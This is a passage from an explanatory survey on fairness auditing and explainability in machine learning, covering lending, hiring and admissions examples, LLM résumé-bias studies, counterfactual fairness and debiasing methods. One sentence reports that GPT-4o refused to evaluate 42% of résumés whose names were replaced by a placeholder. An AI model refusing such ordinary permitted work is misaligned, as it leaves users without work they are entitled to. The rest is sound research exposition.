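| Explanation shown | Not told, sound model | Not told, flawed model | Told, sound model | Told, flawed model |
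|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned, every type of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only the group that received both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. These scores measure how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the analyst must name in advance.

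The experiments covered image models, and the flaws were unrelated to demographic groups. A lender's postcode column is easier to notice than a blurred background because it appears by name in every list of feature scores. A combination of ordinary-looking inputs that reveals ethnicity may be much harder to spot. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the flaw is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective after all.

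### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

An explanation can also describe the model better for one group than for another. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how often the simple model behind an explanation makes the same prediction as the original model. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group fell below its average.

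| Prediction and groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| High income, by sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam, by race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care, by sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The differences were mostly small for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear formulas resemble it more closely. SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used every input, since its values then add up to the model's exact score. But people often find shorter explanations more useful, and gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to a subset of the inputs.

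The worst-served group can be the majority. For the neural network that predicted income, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average. Both figures can be right only if that sex makes up about two thirds of the records, as men do in this dataset.

Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that an explanation misstates the gap between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors in the two groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, but the simple model that explains it approves 60% and 50%. The explanation's average errors are 0 and +10 points, so an auditor who relies on it will find a gap of 10 points instead of 20.

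Errors in opposite directions cancel in this average, so low fidelity doesn't necessarily distort the group gap. In the income data, LIME's average error differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, despite the 20.6-point difference in fidelity. An auditor using those explanations would get the overall gap nearly right, even though the explanations for many men wouldn't match the model's predictions.

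*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, suggests that minority groups may more often lie where the original model's boundary between approval and refusal is curved, which LIME's linear formula fits badly, or where the data has few records. This could make LIME's explanations less faithful for those groups. The survey credits Begley and colleagues with showing that explanations are less faithful for minority patients, but their paper used only income and reoffending data and did not test this. Balagopalan and colleagues offer better evidence on causes. When they used only inputs that revealed little about a patient's sex, most of the fidelity gaps in the intensive-care data nearly disappeared, although one measure still showed gaps of up to 6.6 points.

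A version of LIME that gives extra weight to cases it first got wrong reduced the gaps in fidelity between groups for neural networks in three of the four datasets. When decision trees were used to explain a whole model, training them on equal numbers from each group made little difference in most cases. A lender that gives applicants such explanations therefore needs to measure their fidelity separately for each group, as it does with approval rates.

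## Finding bias by changing the input

An auditor who can run the lender's model can test it directly instead of relying on a simplified copy. The auditor can change the recorded sex on an application, run the model on both versions and compare the results. This test uses two versions of one application, whereas Shapley scores average over many altered applications.

### Switching an attribute or a name

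Suppose the lender's formula subtracts 0.05 from women's scores. A man who scores 0.69 would score 0.64 as a woman and be denied the loan, because the threshold is two thirds. A man who scores 0.80 would score 0.75 and still get it. Switching the applicant's gender changes the decision only for people near the threshold, so the auditor should compare scores as well as decisions.

Résumés rarely state an applicant's race, so researchers change the name to signal a different race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) randomly assigned names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with black-sounding names, and a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more.

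Researchers now run similar experiments on language models. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, took 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare and used a language model to rewrite them in the standard Japanese format. They made 24 versions of each résumé, using 12 male and 12 female first names with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for two jobs per sector. The experiment took 43,200 requests, including those for two attempts to remove the bias.

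With the names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher on average than men with the same résumé, equivalent to one extra point in about 16 of every 100 pairs. Hoffstedde and colleagues then told the models to disregard names and gender, and not to infer gender from a name. Women still scored 0.14 points higher, and the small reduction could be due to chance. Llama 3.3 was the only model without a significant gap at first, but it had one after the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

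Replacing the names with a placeholder removed nearly the whole gap. This follows from the design, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Real résumés can also reveal gender through pronouns, clubs or career breaks, which a name filter would leave in place. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the résumés that contained it.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés by pairing male and female identities with six racial or ethnic backgrounds. The versions kept the candidate's qualifications and past jobs but changed the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording together. A woman might be described as a "people manager" and a man as a "technical lead". Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary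 recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

The models could have been responding to gender or to the added wording. To separate the two, Keita and colleagues paired male names with female-coded wording, and female names with male-coded wording, in 300 résumés and tested four models. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate for all four models in both the recruiter and expert roles. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three models in the recruiter role and one in the expert role. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the wording, some of which, such as "technical lead", an employer might reasonably treat as a qualification.

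Women did better in the Japanese scores and men did better in the salary estimates, but the same model can show both patterns. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from around 2023, including GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, yet most models offered them lower pay. An auditor who tested only hiring would have found a bias against men and missed the bias against women in most models' pay offers.

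### When other inputs depend on the attribute

A lender can pass the switching test by leaving the protected attribute out of the model. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost would have passed, because race was not one of its inputs. The test changes only the protected attribute, not inputs such as income and postcode that may depend on a person's group.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a broader comparison. They call a decision counterfactually fair if it would be the same in a world where the person belonged to a different group. To work out what else would differ in that world, the auditor needs a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

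```
group ───────────────┐
                     ├──→ income ──→ score
other circumstances ─┘
```

Suppose discrimination by employers lowers incomes in group B by $10,000. In thousands of dollars, income is 45 + u in group A and 35 + u in group B, where u stands for all the other circumstances that affect a person's income. The lender's score is 0.25 + 0.01 × income. An applicant from group B earns $40,000, scores 0.65 and does not get a loan. Kusner and colleagues calculate the alternative in three steps:

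1. Change the applicant's group from B to A.
2. Compute the unobserved part from the applicant's actual record. Since 40 = 35 + u, u is 5.
3. Recompute the other inputs and the score. Income becomes 45 + 5 = 50 and the score becomes 0.75.

The applicant would have received the loan as a member of group A, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair, even though the formula never mentions the group. In most cases an auditor can only estimate a range for u, so the definition compares probabilities. If D_A and D_B are the decisions with the group set to A or B, x is the applicant's record and g is the applicant's real group, the condition is:

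P(D_A = approve | x, g) = P(D_B = approve | x, g)

The lender could meet this condition by scoring u instead of income. But nobody records u, and its value depends on the estimate that discrimination lowered incomes by $10,000. If it lowered them by only $1,000, the applicant would have scored 0.66 in group A, which is still under the threshold, so the same refusal would count as fair.

Researchers disagree about how much this definition adds to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. In Rosenblatt's tests on several datasets, two simple methods beat three designed for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity,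 and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

Demographic parity alone does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. For example, a lender could approve the half of group A with the highest u and the half of group B with the lowest u. The approval rates would be equal, but every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they belonged to the other group. Rosenblatt's proposal to preserve the order of individuals within each group would rule this out. Counterfactual fairness can also fail to produce demographic parity when something links group and score without being an effect of the group.

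### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

A causal diagram can also split a gap between groups into the parts that each causal path produces. Suppose the lender now subtracts 0.05 from the score of everyone in group B and adds 0.10 for applicants over 40. Half of group A is over 40, but only a fifth of group B is, because group B arrived in a recent wave of migration and most were young. If u averages zero in both groups, the average score is 0.75 in group A and 0.57 in group B.

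| Path | Route | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | group → score | 0.05 |
| Indirect | group → income → score | 0.10 |
| Spurious | group ← migration → age → score | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.18 |

An auditor measures the direct effect by changing the group in the formula and leaving incomes as they are in group B. The auditor then measures the indirect effect by changing the incomes to what they would be in group A. The remaining 0.03 is spurious, meaning that group membership does not cause it. Being in a different group would not have changed anyone's age, so a score based on u and age would be counterfactually fair and still average 0.03 higher in group A. The switching test finds only the direct effect.

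Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, women were admitted at about the same rate as men, and sometimes at a slightly higher one, but more of them applied to departments with few places per applicant, so the gap came mainly through the choice of department. A causal diagram can't be used to decide whether the university should have accepted a gap that arose this way.

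Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, split the indirect path in hiring into two parts: education and work experience, which an employer may be able to justify considering, and names and addresses, which act as proxies for sex and race. Changing the name on a fixed résumé cannot separate these parts, because the qualifications never vary. Yu and colleagues instead generated 60,884 résumés from American population statistics, so that education, experience, name and home state vary with sex and race roughly as they do in the country. The models that scored the résumés for five occupations were mostly small or older ones.

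In 6 of 120 tests, the direct and indirect effects nearly canceled out, so an auditor who looked only at the overall effect would have found no bias. In 53 tests, both qualifications and proxies contributed to the result. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests whose résumés had no photograph and did not state sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from other details, such as names. But their diagram assigns names to the proxy path, so an inference from a name should count as indirect. Their method merges variables with many possible values into broad categories, which may have moved some of the influence of names into the direct effect. They have not yet tested the method on models with a known bias.

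### Altered inputs that cannot exist

Some changes to an application produce a person who could not exist. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of an employer whose model gives a bonus only to men, in a place where the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave. If a woman has taken this leave, an auditor cannot change her sex and keep the rest of her record, because no man can have taken it. The decision depends entirely on sex, but the auditor cannot prove this by comparing her with a man whose record is otherwise the same.

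Ignoring such constraints can also make a fair rule look unfair. Suppose a model offers free training to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. The rule mentions maternity leave, a protected attribute, but only employed people can be on maternity leave, so it offers training to everyone without a job.

Cooper and Bousdira propose judging a decision by its explanations instead. They define an explanation as a minimal set of the person's inputs that guarantees the decision for every possible person who shares them. If another explanation covers all the same people and more, they discard the narrower one. A decision is unfair if every remaining explanation includes a protected attribute. For the refused bonus, "took parental leave" guarantees the refusal, but "is a woman" guarantees it for more people. Only the second explanation remains, so the refusal is unfair.

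This approach requires a complete list of constraints that hold without exception, but most links between a lender's inputs are only tendencies. For example, an applicant from group B is unlikely to live in a certain postcode but could, so a rule based on that postcode could pass as fair. The causal methods can account for such tendencies but need estimates of their strength.

### Whether race or sex can change on its own

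Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have a more basic objection to causal diagrams of discrimination. The diagrams assume modularity, which means that one causal link can change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex and race, because many of their supposed effects are part of what these categories are.

They illustrate the point with religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. Modularity would then imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing what Catholicism means or its other effects. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is.

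In the Berkeley case, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex as a social category partly consists of patterns such as more men than women applying to study mathematics. Calculating how women would fare if both sexes applied at equal rates therefore describes a different society, in which sex would mean something else. They doubt that the result shows whether admissions are discriminatory in our society. Rejecting people for having attached earlobes, they argue, would be arbitrary but would lack the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because society does not otherwise treat people differently by earlobe. They recommend drawing diagrams of what makes up a social category, so that people can debate which uses of it are wrong.

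Several researchers have replied by redefining what the test changes. According to Mossé and colleagues, Greiner and Rubin refer to the perception of race, Weinberger to signals of race, and Sen and Wasow to the separate components of race. These replies fit résumé studies well because the name on a résumé is a signal of race that researchers can change.

Mossé and colleagues find these replies inadequate and defend the idea that race itself can be a cause. They imagine a bird trained to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson one, we can say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Turning a red object blue always changes its shade too, but color still causes the pecking. Similarly, race can summarize a person's appearance, ancestry and social conditions, and changing it always changes some of these. Race works as a cause if the different ways of changing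 it have about the same effect, as different shades of red do for the bird. People still have to decide which details belong to race.

The experiment by Keita and colleagues shows how difficult this can be. Names and pronouns affected salary estimates differently than gender-coded wording did, so the models did not respond to gender as a single attribute. This result depends on judging that the wording is part of gender rather than a description of qualifications.

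The objection matters least for name-switching tests, which show that a model responds to a name on an otherwise identical page. It matters more for counterfactual fairness, which requires estimating how someone's life would have gone in another group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly points out that anyone using this definition must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and how to judge how close they are to the real one.

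### Unequal recourse

A counterfactual explanation starts from the opposite decision and looks for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. Fragkathoulas and colleagues warn against confusing this with counterfactual fairness, which specifies the change in advance and uses a causal model to work out its effects.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal an inequality that doesn't show up in approval rates. Suppose a lender scores applicants out of 100 and refuses half of each group. Refused applicants in group A need 5 more points on average to be approved, and those in group B need 20. The lender satisfies demographic parity, but a refused applicant in group A might qualify by paying off one credit card, while one in group B might need years.

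Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe a measure called burden, which averages the distance between each person's input xᵢ and the closest input xᵢ′ that the model would approve:

burden(G) = (1/|G|) Σᵢ distance(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

An auditor can complement demographic parity by calculating the burden for everyone the lender refused. The auditor can complement an error-based criterion, such as equal opportunity, by including only refused people who would have repaid. If distance is measured in missing points, the burdens in the example are 5 and 20.

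Distance is usually measured on the inputs themselves, so someone has to decide how $4,000 less debt compares with another year in the same job. The same change can also take some people more effort, since paying off $4,000 is harder on a low income. And one change may cause others. An applicant who takes a better-paid job resets their years in the current job to zero, and may still not get the loan. A method that uses a causal diagram can account for these effects by measuring the effort an action takes and recomputing the inputs it changes.

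The average can also rise when a group's situation improves. Suppose half of the refused applicants in group B need 5 points and half need 35, for an average of 20. If the lender starts approving those who need 5, nobody is worse off, but the average rises to 35 because only the applicants furthest from approval remain. Counting the newly approved people as zero would give an average of 17.5. An auditor should report burden alongside approval rates and state which applicants the average includes.

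### One refusal, many explanations

Burden also depends on which counterfactual explanation the auditor uses, because there may be many for the same decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a lender refuses. Two of the five changes that would lead to approval are:

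| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €28,000 | €26,000 |
| Gender | Male | Female |
| Employment | Temporary | Permanent |
| Age | 30 | 31 |
| Inputs changed | 2 | 3 |
| Distance after rescaling | 1.044 | 1.025 |

Explanation 1 is the best of the five if the lender prefers to change as few inputs as possible, and it shows that gender matters, while Explanation 2 is best if the lender prefers the shortest distance, and it does not mention gender. Both preferences are common, so a lender that wants to hide the role of gender can choose Explanation 2 and then justify the choice by saying it prefers the shortest distance.

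Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the top-ranked one under the preference the lender really uses. They studied whether an outside auditor could detect this at each of three levels of access to the lender's procedure. Detection was often difficult even with full access. Cherry-picking often affected the usual quality measures, such as distance and the number of inputs changed, less than ordinary variation between explanations did. They recommend standardized, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch manipulation afterwards. In this example, the lender would have to commit to a way of ranking explanations before seeing any of them.

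An auditor with access to the model can also test the role of gender directly by changing only the woman's gender, but has to compare scores rather than decisions. If the lender's list of explanations is complete, this change would not get her the loan, because no explanation on the list changes gender alone. The model could still score her higher as a man.

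## Using explanations to correct a model

Once an explanation has shown that the lender's model depends on group membership, the lender has to change the model. The simplest repair is to delete the group membership input and retrain. But retraining also adjusts all the other weights and can give more weight to proxies.

### What deleting an input does to the others

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of all applicants have a high income. Group A makes up 75% of the high earners and 25% of the low earners. The lender trains on loan officers' past decisions, which favored group A, and finds this formula, in which each input is 1 or 0:

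score = 0.4 + 0.2 × high income + 0.1 × group A

The share of people in group A rises by 0.5 between low and high incomes. If the lender deletes the group column and retrains, income takes over part of the group's effect, and its weight becomes:

0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25

High earners get the extra 0.05 because most of them belong to the group that the loan officers favored, not because of their income.

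Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, set out to remove the influence of the protected attribute while preserving that of the other inputs. One way to do this is to train the model with the group column and then average each applicant's score over the groups, weighted by their shares of the population:

new score(x) = P(A) × f(x, A) + P(B) × f(x, B)

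In the example this gives 0.45 + 0.2 × high income, so income keeps its original weight.

| | Score, low income | Score, high income | Gap between groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group included | 0.40 (B) or 0.50 (A) | 0.60 (B) or 0.70 (A) | 0.200 |
| Group deleted, model retrained | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| Group averaged out | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.100 |

The lender needs to know people's groups to train the model but not to make decisions. A gap of 0.10 remains because 75% of group A and only 25% of group B have a high income. If discrimination by employers caused that difference, averaging does not correct for it. Deck and colleagues stress that such repairs depend on a moral judgment about where group differences come from, and that researchers often leave this judgment unstated.

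### Estimating the effect of one training record

The loan officers' favoritism entered the model through the training data, so the lender might look for the records responsible. It could remove each record in turn, retrain and measure the gap again, but that takes one training run per record. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes them as a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a record as proportional to its weight in training.

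If θ stands for the model's weights, removing record z from n records changes them by about:

change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on this record responds to small changes in the weights. The Hessian H measures how sharply the average loss curves around its lowest point. The more sharply it curves, the less a single record can move the weights. To estimate the effect on fairness, the lender multiplies this change by the gradient of the gap:

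change in gap ≈ ∇gap(θ) · (change in θ)

A model with one weight shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose the lender gives everyone the same score, and 60 of its 100 past borrowers repaid. The score with the lowest squared error is 0.60. For a borrower who defaulted, the gradient is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 and the Hessian is 2, so the estimated increase in the score from removing that borrower is 1.2/(2 × 100) = 0.006. The actual increase is 60/99 − 0.60 ≈ 0.0061.

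The estimate becomes less accurate when the lender removes many records. Adding up the estimates for 20 defaulters predicts a score of 0.72, but the true score after removing them is 60/80 = 0.75. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several studies in which such sums misjudged the effect of a group of records.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the records, so the same data can produce different models. They propose estimating how a record changes the range of models that training might produce. If a lender retrains once and sees a smaller gap, the improvement may be due to chance.

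### Finding records that people can describe

A list of several hundred influential borrowers would not tell the lender much. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, built a system called Gopher that looks for subsets with a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". It measures a subset's responsibility for the gap as the share of the gap that would disappear without it:

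responsibility = (old gap − new gap) / old gap

The search has four steps:

1. List all subsets that a single condition defines, and discard those below a minimum size, such as 5% of the training data.
2. Combine conditions, keeping a combination only if its responsibility is higher than that of both its parts.
3. Rank the subsets by responsibility divided by their share of the data, which favors small subsets with large effects.
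4. Skip any subset that overlaps too much with one ranked above it.

Retraining the model without each candidate subset would take too long. A dataset of 1,000 bank customers produced 13,625 candidates when each could be defined by up to four conditions. Gopher therefore estimates the effect of removing each subset, using a more accurate version of the influence function that accounts for links between the removed records. Pradhan and colleagues then retrained the model without the top-ranked subsets to measure their actual effects.

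In the bank data, a logistic regression that predicted credit risk favored older people. Removing women aged 45 or over, who made up 5% of the training data, cut the demographic parity gap by 55.2%. Removing men of that age who had duly repaid all their loans, another 6.25%, cut it by 35.8%. The researchers inspected these records and found that most were labeled "low risk".

This does not establish that the labels are wrong. If older customers really did repay more often, the bank would be narrowing the gap by removing accurate records. Pradhan and colleagues say the subsets may contain errors and suggest checking them against information about how the data was collected.

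The census income data contains a known error of this kind. It gives household income for married people, most of whom are men, so men appear to earn more than they do. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost the whole gap between men and women. Yet this subset was not among Gopher's top three, probably because the model was a neural network, for which Pradhan and colleagues report that influence functions greatly underestimated the real effects. They instead attribute the omission to a low ranking score, but dividing the subset's responsibility, near 1, by its share of the data, 0.47, gives a score of about 2.1, while the first-ranked subset's measured effect gives only 1.5.

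Planting bad records in the training data is a better way to test whether influence estimates can find them. Pradhan and colleagues added records designed to make a model less fair, sorted the training data into clusters of similar records, and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted records. A standard outlier detector found none of them because they resembled the real records.

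### Removing records or giving them less weight

Developers can also use influence scores directly, without describing the records. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how removing each record would change the average loss in each group. If removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the other, the record becomes a candidate for a lower weight. The method then finds the smallest total reduction in weights that narrows the gap by a chosen amount while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit, and retrains the model.

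For logistic regression, this cut the demographic parity gap by an average of 54% across seven datasets. The next table gives results for neural networks. Each cell shows the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, followed by accuracy. The last column shows results for a simpler method, which weights each combination of group and label in inverse proportion to its frequency.

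| Data and attribute | Ordinary network | IFFair | Simple weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.202 (84.2%) | 0.142 (84.1%) | 0.109 (80.3%) |
| Reoffending, race | 0.282 (62.0%) | 0.118 (61.7%) | 0.076 (59.2%) |
| Use of medical care, race | 0.203 (85.2%) | 0.067 (85.2%) | 0.098 (78.5%) |
| Credit risk, age | 0.196 (76.0%) | 0.052 (79.0%) | 0.428 (76.0%) |

The simple weights narrowed the gap further in the first two rows but lowered accuracy by several points, whereas IFFair barely lowered it. The credit figures come from a dataset of only 1,000 people, so chance probably explains some of the large differences in that row.

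Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, removed records from the training data. They worked mostly with image models, including one that classified faces as young or old. Its training data had 40,000 images of young women or old men and 10,000 of old women or young men, so the model could use gender to predict age. Its accuracy was 56.7% for the group it classified least accurately.

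Jain and colleagues estimated how much each training image helped or harmed accuracy for each group in a small validation set, then removed the most harmful images. Removing about 10,000 images raised accuracy for the worst-served group to 75.6%, whereas balancing the data would have meant discarding 30,000. The estimates take a lot of computation because they usually combine 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

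Many of the most harmful images had labeling errors, especially in subsets such as young people with gray hair. When the researchers removed the five most harmful of these subsets entirely, accuracy for the worst-served group reached only 68.4%. Removing subsets that a person can describe therefore achieved about three fifths of the improvement from removing individually chosen images.

Machine unlearning adjusts a trained model to behave as if certain examples had never been in its training data, which avoids full retraining. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, 2025) reports that unlearning biased examples or features reduced the demographic parity gap between men and women by up to 97% in a smile-detection model, with little loss of accuracy. Making a model forget a whole demographic group is riskier. When Haruna and Dauda (2026) tried this on models that match images with text,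 in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, the bias moved to other groups, mostly those of the same gender rather than the same age.

Someone refused a loan might ask which training records led to that decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) looks for a small number of training labels that, if reversed, would change the person's outcome. There are more than 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels from 10,000, so the method first ranks the records by their effect in a linear model and by how similar their activations in the network are to those of the person's own record. It then reverses the top labels one at a time, retraining after each, until the prediction changes.

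In more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, the method needed to change only a small share of the labels, and it found suitable labels more often and faster than influence functions did. But a decision that depends on a few labels may still be fair, because the labels may be correct, and a person near the threshold could get a different decision after almost any change to the data. The result is more useful as a list of records for the lender to check.

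### Editing a readable model

A lender with a readable model can change the formula itself. An additive model, for example, has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(days worked) + f₃(postcode)

The lender can plot each curve and change any part it cannot justify. If the curve for days worked dips for people who took a year off, and most of them were on maternity leave, the lender can flatten the dip.

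In the best-known example of what such curves can reveal, Caruana and colleagues found that their model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it (*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). Hospitals had treated the patients with asthma more intensively, which improved their survival. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to discharge might therefore have sent high-risk patients home. Because the model was additive, the researchers could see the asthma term and a doctor could correct it.

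Editing a curve also avoids the problem with deleting an input, if the lender does not retrain the model afterwards. In the income example, replacing the group term with its average of 0.05 gives 0.45 + 0.2 × high income, the same formula as averaging over the groups. Retraining without the group term would raise income's weight from 0.2 to 0.25.

This works only if the curves correctly separate the effects of the inputs. When two inputs are strongly correlated, training can divide an effect between their curves in several ways that fit the data almost equally well, so flattening one curve may leave part of the effect in the other. Fragkathoulas and colleagues also warn that readable models may be less accurate when the data has complex patterns.

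### Rules about the direction of an effect

A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an input's effect during training. For example, the lender can require that more income never lowers the score if everything else stays the same:

f(higher income, other inputs) ≥ f(lower income, other inputs)

Suppose 72 of 100 past borrowers who earned $40,000 to $50,000 repaid their loans, but only 33 of the 50 who earned $50,000 to $60,000 did. A model that fits each band separately gives scores of 0.72 and 0.66. If the lender's threshold is two thirds, it approves the lower earners and refuses the higher earners, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the model is constrained so that the score never falls as income rises, the best fit pools the two bands. Both then score (72 + 33)/150 = 0.70, and the lender approves both.

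*Deontological Ethics by Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) proposed using such constraints to express ethical rules. One rule is that a model should not penalize people for a good attribute. Wang and Gupta showed that ordinary models can break this rule, for instance by scoring some law students lower for having better grades. Another is to favor the less fortunate, so that if two people are otherwise identical, the more disadvantaged one never gets the lower score.

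These rules are easy to explain to a refused applicant, and unlike group criteria, they protect every individual. But they limit only the direction of an effect, not its size. The formula in which income's weight had risen to 0.25 satisfies the rule about income, even though part of that weight comes from favoritism toward group A. The lender would also need an ordinary fairness constraint to limit the gap between groups.

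### Putting the explanation in the loss

Neural networks have no single curve to edit, but a developer can add a penalty for relying on a forbidden input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalized the model's gradient with respect to such inputs, which measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. In a simplified form, with input j forbidden, training minimizes:

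L(f) + λ × average of (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

The ordinary fairness penalties described earlier depend on the groups' outcomes. This one depends on an explanation of how the model reaches them.

In one experiment, researchers added a gray patch to images of handwritten digits. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network relied on the patch and did badly on the test images, while a network penalized for relying on the patch learned to use the digit's shape.

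The penalty worked well there because the network could use the digit's shape instead, which was the right feature to use. When the forbidden input is a protected attribute, the network may rely on proxies instead. In the income example, a penalty that halves the weight of group A from 0.10 to 0.05 raises the weight of income to 0.225. A penalty that brings the group's weight to zero raises income's weight to 0.25, as deletion does. The income network that Begley and colleagues retrained showed the same effect.

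*Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, 2021) proposes a training penalty that can detect some proxies for a protected attribute. It penalizes the attribute's Shapley value in a second model, which is trained to predict the first model's scores and has the attribute among its inputs. If the first model relies on proxies, the attribute may help predict its scores and so receive a large Shapley value, even though the first model never uses it.

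Other researchers combine deletion with an ensemble. According to Deck and colleagues, several papers use LIME to check whether a model relies on protected attributes, train a pool of models with inputs left out, and merge the models' predictions. Deck and colleagues object that proxies for protected attributes remain a problem here too.

### When the group needs its own pattern

All these repairs assume that group membership should not affect the prediction. This assumption can harm a group if the same input means something different for its members. Deck and colleagues give the example of admission tests, where students who can afford training and repeated attempts get higher scores. The same score may therefore indicate more ability in a student who could not afford them.

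Suppose a college has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Preparation adds about ten points to scores in group A, so applicants from group A succeed at the college if they scored at least 70, and those from group B succeed if they scored at least 60. Of these applicants, 160 from group A and 40 from group B scored between 60 and 69.

| | Wrong decisions, group A | Wrong decisions, group B | Total |
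|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs, 70 and 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cutoff at 70 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| One cutoff at 60 | 160 | 0 | 160 |

A model that cannot use group membership has to apply one cutoff to everyone. Training selects a cutoff of 70 because that causes fewer errors overall, and the college turns away 40 applicants from group B who would have succeeded. Averaging the predictions over the groups does not help. For scores between 60 and 69, the model with the group column predicts 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, still a refusal.

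Deck and colleagues mention a similar problem in detecting hate speech. The language of hate speech depends on the group it targets, and a model that accounts for this can be both more accurate and fairer.

An explanation of the college's model would look much like one of the lender's first model, since both rely on group membership. Removing the effect of group membership makes the lender's model fairer, because that effect came from loan officers favoring group A, but it makes the college's model less fair, because the test measures the groups differently. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs evidence about how the labels and inputs came about.

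### Letting people correct explanations

Instead of fixing a rule in advance, a developer can ask a person to judge explanations one at a time. Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, describe a method for this, which repeats the following steps:

1. Train the model and show the user several measures of its fairness.
2. Pick the unlabeled applicant whose score is closest to the threshold.
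3. Ask the user for the correct label. If the model's prediction was wrong, add the applicant to the training data with that label.
4. If the prediction was right, show the user its Shapley values. The user flags the explanation if being a woman counted toward a refusal or being a man counted toward an approval.
5. For each flagged explanation, add the applicant and a copy with the opposite gender but the same label.

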